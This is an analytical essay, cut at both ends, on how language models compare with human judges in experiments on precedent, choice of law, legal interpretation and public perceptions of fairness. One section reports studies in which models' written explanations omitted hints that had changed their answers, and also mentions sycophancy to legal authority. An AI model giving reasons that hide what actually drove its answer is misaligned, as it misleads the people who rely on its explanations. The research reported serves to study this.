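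Other experiments make chance a less likely explanation for the judges' indifference to precedent. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries that also found no effect of precedent. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the few experiments that directly test whether law affects judges' rulings and called the effect "puzzlingly weak".

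*Judge AI* concludes that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which overstates its results. The model upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when the precedent favoured upholding it, and in 76 percent when the precedent favoured reversing it. Only 61 of its 100 rulings followed the precedent, and a program that always upheld convictions would have followed it in 50. GPT-4o was more formalist than the judges, who followed the precedent in 13 of 31 cases, but less formalist than the students. None of these rulings was necessarily a legal mistake, because the precedent was only persuasive, meaning that a judge may depart from it.

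The model and the judges also worked from slightly different materials. The trial judgments averaged 164,000 words and the earlier decisions 37,000, which was more than GPT-4o could process at once, so Posner and Saran had it work from its own summaries. The judges had the full texts but not enough time to read them, since an average trial judgment alone would take about 11 hours at 250 words a minute.

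The 100 runs differ only because the software makes some random choices as it writes, so they are not equivalent to 100 judges who have led different lives. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed. Their statistical tests show how consistently one model responds to the precedent, but provide little evidence of how another model would rule.

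### Telling the model to judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o rule more like the human judges. In one, they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. Those predictions were close to the overall result, since 23 of the 31 real judges upheld the conviction. But the share of judges who upheld it ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the version, a difference the predictions missed.

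They also told the model that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Its opinions mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation, but only to dismiss it, and it treated the two defendants no differently. Instead, the effect of precedent disappeared. The average gap between the model's rates and the judges' narrowed from 21 points to 18 because the earlier decision now had little effect on the model's rulings, as with the judges'. Someone who looked only at the average might have thought the instruction had worked.

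Another attempt used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller. In it, trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their group, and five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how each judge would rule on Horvat's appeal when the precedent was against him. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. They then told the model to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to reason as a legal realist, it discussed the realities of modern warfare but used them to justify the existing rule.

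Posner and Saran doubt that training the model on published opinions would have helped. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the experiment, but none mentioned it in their reasons.

GPT-4o's rulings changed most when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It then disagreed with the court much more often if the precedent favoured reversal, which suggests that part of its reluctance to reverse came from being told to act as an appeal judge. The defendant's character now made a difference too, which Posner and Saran describe as bringing the model closer to human judges. But they also report that it was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the judges' tendency.

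Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment with newer models and different settings. In 12 of 14 repeats, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were the two repeats with GPT-4.1, one at each setting. Some newer models followed precedent more strictly than the students did. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60. A program that always followed the precedent would differ by about 34 and 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed it almost every time.

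A few of the newer models did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that these models noticed subtle details that GPT-4o's summaries had lost. This is unlikely, because those details were only in the agreed facts and the parties' arguments, which GPT-4o received in full. The difference probably comes from the models themselves. It was also inconsistent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro at one setting was harder on the sympathetic defendant.

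### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism*, which a journal accepted in October 2026, uses a road accident because few American judges will ever hear a war-crimes appeal. The case comes from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska does not, and the judge must decide which state's law applies.

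Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived.
- **The place.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
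- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or the driver was the more deserving person. The details included whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

If the friends lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, for example, a Wyoming court should award $250,000 and a South Dakota court $750,000. The three changes make eight versions, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each, this time with the complete papers. It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave the correct answer in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 percent. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

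The judges' score looks little better than chance and is slightly worse than the 33 they would have got right by choosing Nebraska every time. But they did much better under Wyoming's rule, where 10 of 13 were right, than under South Dakota's standard, where 22 of 48 were. Most of the apparent errors came under South Dakota's standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one right answer. The guidance given to the judges says that the friends' shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, but it also tells them to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place. If a judge could reasonably choose either state, neither choice counts as an error.

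On that view, the fair comparison is 10 of 13 judges against 100 of 100 runs in Wyoming, a shortfall of three judges. At least two of those three avoided the Kansas limit by appealing to a public policy exception. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota also becomes less impressive, because it means the model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule 100 times in a row.

Yet many of the judges in South Dakota don't seem to have been using their discretion. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states, which is a plain misunderstanding. The driver had moved by the time of the trial, but the test depends on where the friends lived when the accident happened. Posner and Saran quote one judge's opinion at length as an example of reasonable discretion, since it lists the many connections between the case and Kansas. But even that judge suggested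 that the driver may have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, although the case papers said he had lived there all his life.

GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested on this case before GPT-5, made the same kind of mistake. It was wrong in 21 runs, all in South Dakota. In 12 of them it also looked at where the friends lived after the accident, and in seven it gave Nebraska's lack of a limit as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. None of the judges who made the same wrong choice mentioned the limit. GPT-5's opinions contained no such errors.

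GPT-5's score of 100 percent probably doesn't reflect memory of the published experiment. When Posner and Saran showed it the papers and asked where they came from, it could not identify the source and more than once confidently credited Cass Sunstein. Telling the model it was taking part in an experiment did not change its score. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent, o4-mini 79 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong because it always chose the state where the friends lived and ignored the rule it was supposed to apply.

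### Whether a strict judge is a better judge

GPT-5 followed the law as the experiment defined it, and the judges often didn't. *Judge AI* found a similar result with GPT-4o, but Posner and Saran reject many readers' conclusion that the model was the better judge. GPT-4o ruled like the law students, so they argue that if it is a better judge than the professionals, the students are too. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

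Most people would trust an experienced judge over a law student, but mostly for reasons the experiment didn't test. A judge learns how to run a trial, when a witness is probably lying and how a ruling will work in practice. These skills don't necessarily make her better at answering one question of law from a pile of papers in an hour, and her experience doesn't show that the students' answers were wrong. The students weren't purely mechanical either, since they discussed policy in 63 percent of their opinions, compared with 16 percent for the judges and none for GPT-4o.

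Defending the judges requires a case in which the law ought to bend, and Horvat's is a poor example. His work for reconciliation came after the war, so it might justify a shorter sentence, but it is weak evidence about whether he had aided the crimes. Posner and Saran note that remorse could conceivably bear on his intent, though no judge gave that reason. The father who drives into the park to save his daughter is a better example, because his excuse concerns the act itself. If judges free one general but not another because the first behaved better afterwards, the second general and the first one's victims can both fairly complain.

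The limit on damages is a better example. It leaves a disfigured woman with a third of what a court thinks she has lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down limits of this kind. The Kansas court did so in 2019, soon after the experiment, reaching the same result as the judges who had avoided the limit. But the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and he was entitled to know why. The Kansas court explained publicly that the limit violated the right to a jury trial, whereas a judge who writes only that the case has stronger links with Nebraska gives the driver nothing else to dispute.

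Judges can also apply a rule they dislike and say so. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discusses the first experiment. Norton says that if the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result but is bound by a higher court, and urge that court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers when a ruling might hurt them, so that they can settle. These practices keep the law predictable while still letting it change. This is only her own account of how she decides, and judges in the experiments might have described themselves the same way. Neither experiment tested whether a model could do as Norton does, because both asked only for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

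Judges who bend the law can hurt the weaker party. *Judge AI* discusses a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. A statistical model predicted flight much better than the judges did, and using it could have cut the jailing rate by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety, which the law had deliberately excluded. Posner and Saran point out that a realist could see this as judges sensibly adapting a statute that might otherwise have produced unpopular results. But in doing so, judges jailed some people whom the legislature had wanted to release.

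Posner and Saran's best argument for human judges is that when some resist a harsh rule and others apply it, their disagreement shows higher courts and legislators that something is wrong. A model that applies the rule in all 200 runs gives no such signal. They propose that AI might decide minor disputes in which the rules are mechanical and almost everyone accepts the results, with human judges able to review its rulings and take the work back if people stop accepting the results. GPT-5's results support this for Wyoming's rule, but they give little support for handing over cases like those in South Dakota, where the model may have been wrong to find only one answer.

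### What other experiments found

Posner and Saran tested many models but only two cases. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short case descriptions, collecting about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The results confirm that the models are far more rigid than people, but complicate the idea that the models are formalists. People balanced law and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

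Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant pays three days late because she was in hospital. Of 100 judges, 60 might enforce the lease and 40 might refuse. Katz and Zamir's findings suggest that a model told to follow the law would evict her nearly every time, while the same model told to do justice would nearly always let her stay. Whoever wrote the instruction would have decided her case, and every case like it, before anyone heard the facts. Posner and Saran wrote that respect for formal law seemed to be part of GPT's "bones", but that respect may depend more on the instructions than their attempts suggested, because they asked GPT-4o to be a realist judge without telling it to set the law aside.

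Some results also differ between the two sets of experiments. Katz and Zamir found that giving the models precedents had little effect, whereas the precedent clearly changed GPT-4o's rulings in Posner and Saran's war-crimes case. Katz and Zamir also made the models somewhat less formalist by mentioning sympathy or asking for a prediction, something Posner and Saran had not achieved. Six short cases on different subjects are better evidence of a general tendency than one long appeal, though real judges work from long files.

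The rigidity extends to contracts. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up a right under the contract, or shared a loss, when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and all the models were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges were. The paper treats closeness to this average as a minimal standard, and suggests that models which beat the judges on it are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

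A program whose sentences are closer to the judges' average is not necessarily more accurate than the judges. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years in the same case. The average is 8, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always gives 9 years differs from it by only one year. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the judges are wrong by 2.8 years on average and the program by 3. Anyone who always gives a middling sentence will do well when measured against the average. Consistency is still worth having, because without it an offender could get 4 years from one judge and 12 from another.

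Different models can disagree even if each one is consistent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* gave several models identical facts and asked whether a party should break a contract. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100 percent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated that breaking the contract would pay above about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. The models were advising one side, not ruling on a case, but courts might face the same problem. If one court used GPT-5 and a neighbouring court used Claude, each might treat its own litigants alike, while people with the same dispute got opposite answers in the two courts.

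## Whether models' readings of legal texts are stable and their reasons real

Two courts using the same model could also decide identical disputes differently if the model's answer depended on how each judge phrased the question. Some judges already ask chatbots what legal texts mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked several of them what words in an insurance policy and a sentencing rule meant, and published the answers in his opinions.

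### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and a child's injury on the cap led to a lawsuit. Snell's insurance policy covered "landscaping", but his insurer refused to defend him. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruled for the insurer without deciding whether the work was landscaping. It relied on Snell's statement in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, since Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

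Newsom had already spent hours on the word "landscaping." He is a textualist, a judge who gives the words of a legal text their ordinary meaning unless something shows they have a technical one. The dictionaries didn't settle whether landscaping has to involve plants or has to improve how a place looks. He had once regraded his own yard for practical reasons and thought of that as landscaping. In photographs, Snell's trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and didn't want to rule on instinct.

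One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered changes to the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths, fences and water features among the examples. When asked, ChatGPT said that installing an in-ground trampoline could be landscaping. Google's Bard gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that didn't, and added, "There is no right or wrong answer."

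Newsom made his case for consulting models in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He argued that developers train models on vast amounts of everyday writing, and that models can use context to tell a baseball bat from the animal. He added that they cost little to use, while no court has time to survey the public. He also considered a judge who publishes every question and answer more open than one who picks a definition from several dictionaries without explaining the choice. He wanted models to supplement dictionaries, not decide cases. He acknowledged that models can invent facts and that their training text leaves out people who rarely write online. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap.

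The sentencing rule increases a robber's sentence if anyone was "physically restrained". Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money and left within about a minute, without touching the cashier. In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that earlier rulings required the increase, though all three judges thought those rulings were wrong. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but not the whole phrase, so Newsom turned to the chatbots again. He put the same question to Claude twice and got slightly different answers, which worried him. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each. The wording and examples varied, but the answers consistently described bodily force or a physical device such as handcuffs. Newsom concluded that the variation was a good sign, because people stopped in the street would also word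 their answers differently while sharing a common core.

However, 30 answers from three models are not like answers from 30 people, just as GPT-4o's 100 rulings were not like those of 100 judges. How much a model's answers vary depends partly on a randomness setting. Suppose 60 of 100 people would say that Deleon restrained the cashier and 40 would disagree. A model that had learned this split perfectly but always gave the more likely answer would answer yes all 100 times, hiding the disagreement that makes the case hard.

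The common core also settled less than it seemed to, because some of Claude's definitions included blocking a person's path or confining him to a limited space, and a prosecutor could argue that a gunman at the counter does both. Newsom had repeated one question word for word, so his experiment couldn't show whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

### The same question in other words

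The law professor Jonathan Choi tested whether models' readings are stable, using five questions of interpretation that Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to argue that models can help to read contracts. He generated 2,000 rewordings of each question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that he found the answers varied considerably with the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

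Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 rewordings produce answers for the insurer and 800 produce answers for the customer. A judge who asks once will probably get an answer for the insurer and may not suspect that the question was close. If the customer's lawyer tries ten rewordings at random, she has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one answer that helps her client.

Purushothama and colleagues ran a broader test, with 138 invented insurance claims and 15 models. Each claim depended on the meaning of a term such as "accessory" or "internal source", and the researchers asked the models how ordinary speakers would understand it. They put each question in nine forms, keeping the policy and the facts the same. Some forms reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the customer was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

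The model reached the same conclusion in all nine forms of the question in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a claim. The share of claims that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters treated as covered changed by 44 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that the customer was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that the customer was covered.

For example, the conclusions of one of the smallest models split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims. A program that always answered "yes", and always chose option A when it had options, would split five to four on every claim, because "yes" means covered in some forms of the question and not covered in others. The model was probably answering this way without reading the policies.

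GPT-4 did much better. It was unanimous on only five claims, but on average about 7.4 of its nine answers agreed. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing questions. One form asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which Purushothama and colleagues accept is hard for people too. But even without the four forms that most often produced an answer that differed from the rest, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

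These changes count against reasoning from the text because the text didn't change. If the policy's words and the facts determine whether a claim is covered, asking "is he covered?" or "is he not covered?" should lead to the same conclusion. When it doesn't, something besides the policy has affected the result, and no one could give it to the losing party as a reason. A judge who ruled for whichever side's lawyer phrased the question would have the same fault. But the fault comes in degrees, and GPT-4's conclusions mostly stayed the same when the question was reworded, so the policies and facts probably strongly influenced them.

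Some rewordings can reasonably change the answer to a legal question. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a study of whether models are fragile to legal authority and changing legal standards, mentions changes that look neutral but shift the context of interpretation. A careful lawyer might answer "Would most people call this landscaping?" differently from "Does the policy cover this?" A question's politeness should not affect the answer, but the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy cites research suggesting that it may.

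Newsom anticipated some of this. In hindsight, he thought he should have asked only for the general meaning of "landscaping", not whether the trampoline qualified. He also advised judges to try several wordings and models and to report the range of answers. Most of the questions in these tests resemble the one he regretted. But asking for a definition only postpones the problem, because a judge still has to apply it. ChatGPT's definition, which includes paths and fences, doesn't settle whether a trampoline qualifies. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to both kinds of direct question about meaning, and report that extremely subtle changes in wording can reverse the result.

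Judges can also shop among dictionaries, as Newsom pointed out, but readers can look up the definitions a judge passed over, whereas they can't see the questions a judge typed and left out. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. They propose software that displays many answers side by side and keeps a record. Newsom consulted models only after dictionaries had failed to give him an answer, and the three researchers suspect that judges will use models mostly in difficult cases, where the models may be more likely to fail.

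### Checking models against ordinary speakers

A stable answer can still be wrong about how people use a word. Purushothama and colleagues checked models' answers against an earlier study in which more than 1,300 American speakers of English judged the same 138 claims, with about 30 people judging each claim. GPT-4, asked the plainest form of the question, came closest to their judgments. Its answers correctly predicted the majority view on 83 percent of the claims, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

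One of its misses concerned a sculptor who filled an upstairs bath with paint. The bath cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered damage caused by a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, perhaps because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her.

Purushothama and colleagues think one error in every six claims is too many for a tool that judges would use to interpret legal texts. The figure also understates GPT-4's error rate, because they used the people's answers to set the threshold at which its output counted as "covered". But a judge relying on her own sense of English makes errors too. If 70 percent of speakers agree about a claim, a speaker chosen at random will be in the minority 30 percent of the time. The useful comparison is between a model and a judge who are both trying to predict what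 most people think. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin 2026) describes a recent experiment, using words from real cases, in which models did this about as well as judges.

Comparing models with courts is harder. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal texts in eight cases from another federal appeals court were ambiguous, and the model disagreed with the court in four. That is no better than chance, but eight cases are too few to show whether the model usually agrees with courts. Judges also disagree with each other about whether a text is ambiguous.

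Most of these numbers describe models from 2024 or earlier. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial stage, to test Newsom's argument that a model is qualified by the amount of ordinary writing it was trained on. Systems now in use have had far more training. GPT-5 gave 200 correct rulings in the road-accident experiment, regardless of which party was more sympathetic, which suggests that the best systems can ignore irrelevant facts.

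The improvement is uneven, since half of the newer models that could process the full papers in *Judge AI* responded to the defendant's character. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study in which some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to 50 percent of cases, even with the randomness setting at zero. Ho and Martin reported in August 2026 that new research still finds models' judgements about ordinary meaning extremely sensitive to phrasing. A better model that is reliable on a long, carefully prepared case can therefore still be unreliable on a short question that a judge types in a hurry.

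### Whether the models measure ordinary meaning at all

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that a perfectly stable method could still measure the wrong thing. A large and careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would show how hot they believe the sun is, but not its actual temperature.

The gap is narrower for word meanings, because what most speakers think a word covers is close to what Newsom wanted to know, but it still exists. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that when someone asks a model for a meaning, it draws more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, than on how people use them. That would explain why the answers Newsom got read like dictionary entries. It would also make a model less independent of the dictionaries he hoped it would supplement. Companies then adjust the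 models further with human feedback. Ho and Martin give the example of "delve", which ChatGPT overused because much of that feedback came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common.

Waldon and colleagues propose a use of models that depends less on whether their readings are stable and their reasons real. A judge could ask a model for arguments about what "physically restrained" means, look for ones she had missed, and assess each argument herself. A slanted question might produce a slanted list, but she would not be treating the list as evidence of how people speak.

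### Reasons that might not have mattered

ChatGPT said the trampoline was landscaping because it would change the appearance and function of the space. That reason could be a good one without having helped to produce the answer. The explanation alone can't show whether it did, so researchers test this by interfering with the model and observing the result.

One method is to add something that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's explanation mentions its influence. Suppose a model lets the bicycle into the park in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 45 of 100 after researchers add a note that the court clerk would prefer to keep bicycles out. The note has changed about 35 rulings. If the new opinions all discuss pedestrians and quiet and none mentions the clerk, they leave out something that decided the case.

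In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers, using general reasoning questions. They hinted at a wrong answer, or arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the explanations almost never mentioned the hint or the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried hints on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Neither study tested legal reasoning, but a legal brief also contains many hints about which answer its author wants.

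Researchers also test a model's reasons by altering them. They stop the model after it has written that the park rule protects quiet, replace that sentence with one saying that the rule protects pedestrians, and let it continue. If the ruling stays the same whatever the sentence says, the sentence probably played no part in it. This test can be unfair, because a ruling may have two sufficient reasons, and a model, like a human judge, would still reach the same result if it lost one of them.

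Lawyers also test a stated reason by applying it to the next case. If a model excludes the bicycle because it moves faster than people on foot, it should also exclude an electric scooter that goes at the same speed, and it should probably let in a cyclist who is pushing her bicycle. If its answers differ from these and it gives no further reason, it did not follow the principle it stated.

A model's stated reasons can also be its real ones and still rest on a false premise. Ho and Martin gave a recent model questions from a real appeal about the law on TikTok. One question misstated what an earlier case had decided, and the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. Its stated reasons were bad, though they may have been exactly what drove its answer.

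### How judges do on the same tests

Most people wouldn't expect every judge to pass. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned their sympathy, just as the model never mentioned the clerk's note.

Dan Simon, an American scholar of law and psychology, argues in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* that the fault affects much of American judging. He considers it a natural by-product of the mental processes that let people make complex decisions, not a result of dishonesty. An experiment he published with Keith Holyoak in 1999 shows one such process. Students first rated points such as whether an electronic bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system, and found them fairly evenly balanced. They then read about a company that sued an investor for posting a damaging message on a bulletin board. After choosing a side, they rated the points again, and their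 ratings had moved towards the side they had chosen.

A judge whose mind works this way can sincerely write that every consideration favours the winner, although several seemed doubtful to her at first. The reasons in her opinion would then partly result from her decision instead of causing it. Her opinion might also be less helpful to the loser, who would not learn which point nearly went the other way.

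Because models learn from judges' opinions, Simon asks whether developers should have them imitate judges or remove the judges' biases. He thinks removing the biases could make models more faithful to the law than judges are. That is possible, but someone would have to decide which habits were biases. A judge's reluctance to enforce a harsh lease could be a lapse in reasoning, or she could see something the rule doesn't account for.

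A judge's use of a model can also make the reasons less real. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, which found that judges decided cases first and then had a language model write the justification. Because the model always supported the initial decision, the judges had no chance to discover while writing the opinion that their argument didn't work. Many judges say they have made that discovery, and it is one of the few points at which written reasons reliably affect a ruling.

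### A difference in kind or in degree

Grimmelmann and colleagues think that people and models differ in kind. Human interpretation can be more or less reliable or persuasive, they write, but it is always "fundamentally the same kind of thing", whereas a model produces a "simulacrum of interpretation". People accept judges' opinions because they believe the opinions show a judge working forward from the legal sources to a conclusion. Models can write persuasive opinions without doing that work.

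Simon's argument makes this a poor way to separate people from machines, because judges also work backwards from results to reasons. If "mindless" means that the stated reasons don't control the result, then mindlessness is a matter of degree that researchers can measure. Some models are less mindless than others, and a judge who decides on sympathy and cites precedent is somewhat mindless too. Grimmelman and colleagues can reply that judges can at least work forward and sometimes do, but the same experiments could show whether a model sometimes does.

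Judges and models do differ in kind on questions of ordinary meaning. A judge who speaks English is one of the people whose usage gives "landscaping" its meaning, so her hesitation about the trampoline is a small part of the evidence. A model's answer is only an estimate of what such people would say. This limits what a model can contribute, but the estimate can still be accurate even though the model isn't one of those speakers.

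"Mindless" can also mean that there is no one to whom the reasons count as reasons. That meaning is closer to Davis's objection, and tests that use rewording or hints could not settle whether it applies.

The measurable kind has a practical advantage for litigants. A court can run a litigant's case through a model again, with her name changed or the other side's insinuations removed, and find out whether that detail affected the ruling. A judge given the same appeal twice would remember the first hearing, so experiments on judges show only what influences them as a group.

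## How people respond to rulings made by machines

Researchers can study how the public responds to a ruling by describing the same ruling to everyone, but telling some randomly chosen people that a judge made it and the rest that a machine did. They then compare the two groups' answers. Some of these studies measure perceived legitimacy, while others measure whether the procedure seemed fair.

### One opinion, three authors

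*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) used three versions of a dispute over a statute about a public park. In one, the court relied only on its own deliberation. In another, it used AI to research the legal issues. In the last, AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court merely approved it. The opinion was word for word the same in all three.

Avery measured three parts of the "halo" that people see in law. Moral authority is the sense that they should defer to a ruling even when they disagree with it. Moral influence is a ruling's power to change what people think is right. Social signalling is its power to change what they think other people accept, as the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage did.

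People rated the AI-written opinion significantly lower on all three. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. A similar experiment with statutes produced the same ranking.

"Significantly" means chance is unlikely to explain the difference, not that the difference is large. Avery describes the research so far as a few surveys with modest samples and a narrow range of jurisdictions. His results are therefore better evidence of how the three versions rank than of how much they differ.

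He uses the result about research to answer people who regard AI as merely a tool, much like a law clerk. But none of his three versions included a human clerk, and someone who thinks less of an opinion that a judge merely approved might think just as little of it if a clerk had written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya in which Brian Flanagan, Guilherme Almeida, Daniel Chen and Angela Gitahi compared AI and human clerks. Respondents saw an AI clerk's influence on legal outcomes as no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

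Avery may therefore have partly measured disapproval of judges who hand over their work. Kenyans may also see their courts differently from how Avery's participants see theirs, and moral authority is not quite the same as legitimacy. Adding a human clerk to Avery's experiment would help separate these explanations.

### John Smith always loses

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans about three stories involving a 25-year-old man. In the first, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In the second, he was denied bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter after he waved a gun during a bank robbery and the teller died of a heart attack.

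Each participant read one story, in which either a person or an algorithm made the decision. The stories described both as highly competent. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. The gap appeared in all three cases:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
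| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the size of the gap depended on the type of case, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gap twice as wide for prison sentences as for refunds.

The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of judge did. People rated an algorithm refusing bail as fairer than a human arbitrator refusing a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. If so, a public court run by a machine might seem fairer than the private process it replaced.

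### A hearing and a flowchart

A follow-up experiment in March 2021 repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, varying whether John, the defendant, had a hearing and whether the decision could be explained. In the version with a hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Some participants read that the decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Others read that nobody could describe the process in simple terms.

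The average fairness rating was about 4.8 for the human judge and 4.2 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.578. The middle of the scale is 4, so people on average thought the algorithm was slightly fair. Ratings also varied widely. A random person who had read about the human judge would give a higher rating than a random person who had read about the algorithm only about 59 times in 100, counting ties as half.

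A hearing raised the ratings by 0.287 and an understandable decision by 0.295. Together they add 0.582, almost the whole gap between human judges and algorithms, and an algorithm with both features scored about as well as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But a human judge with both features would again score higher, by roughly the original gap. Offsetting is therefore a good argument for machines where human judges decide without hearings and explain little, but a weak one where they already hold hearings and give clear reasons.

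A hearing may also matter less when the decision-maker is a machine. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human decision-maker and 0.13 for an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out why people thought the algorithm less fair. They estimated that beliefs about its accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness 27 percent. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and beliefs about whether he felt he had a voice explained only 2 percent. If they are right, a machine could close much of the gap by being accurate and thorough, without seeming more human.

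That estimate depends on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test. Participants may have decided that the algorithm was unfair and then rated its accuracy lower as a result. They had also just read that it was highly competent, so publishing good accuracy figures might persuade fewer people than Chen and colleagues hope.

### Explaining a refusal

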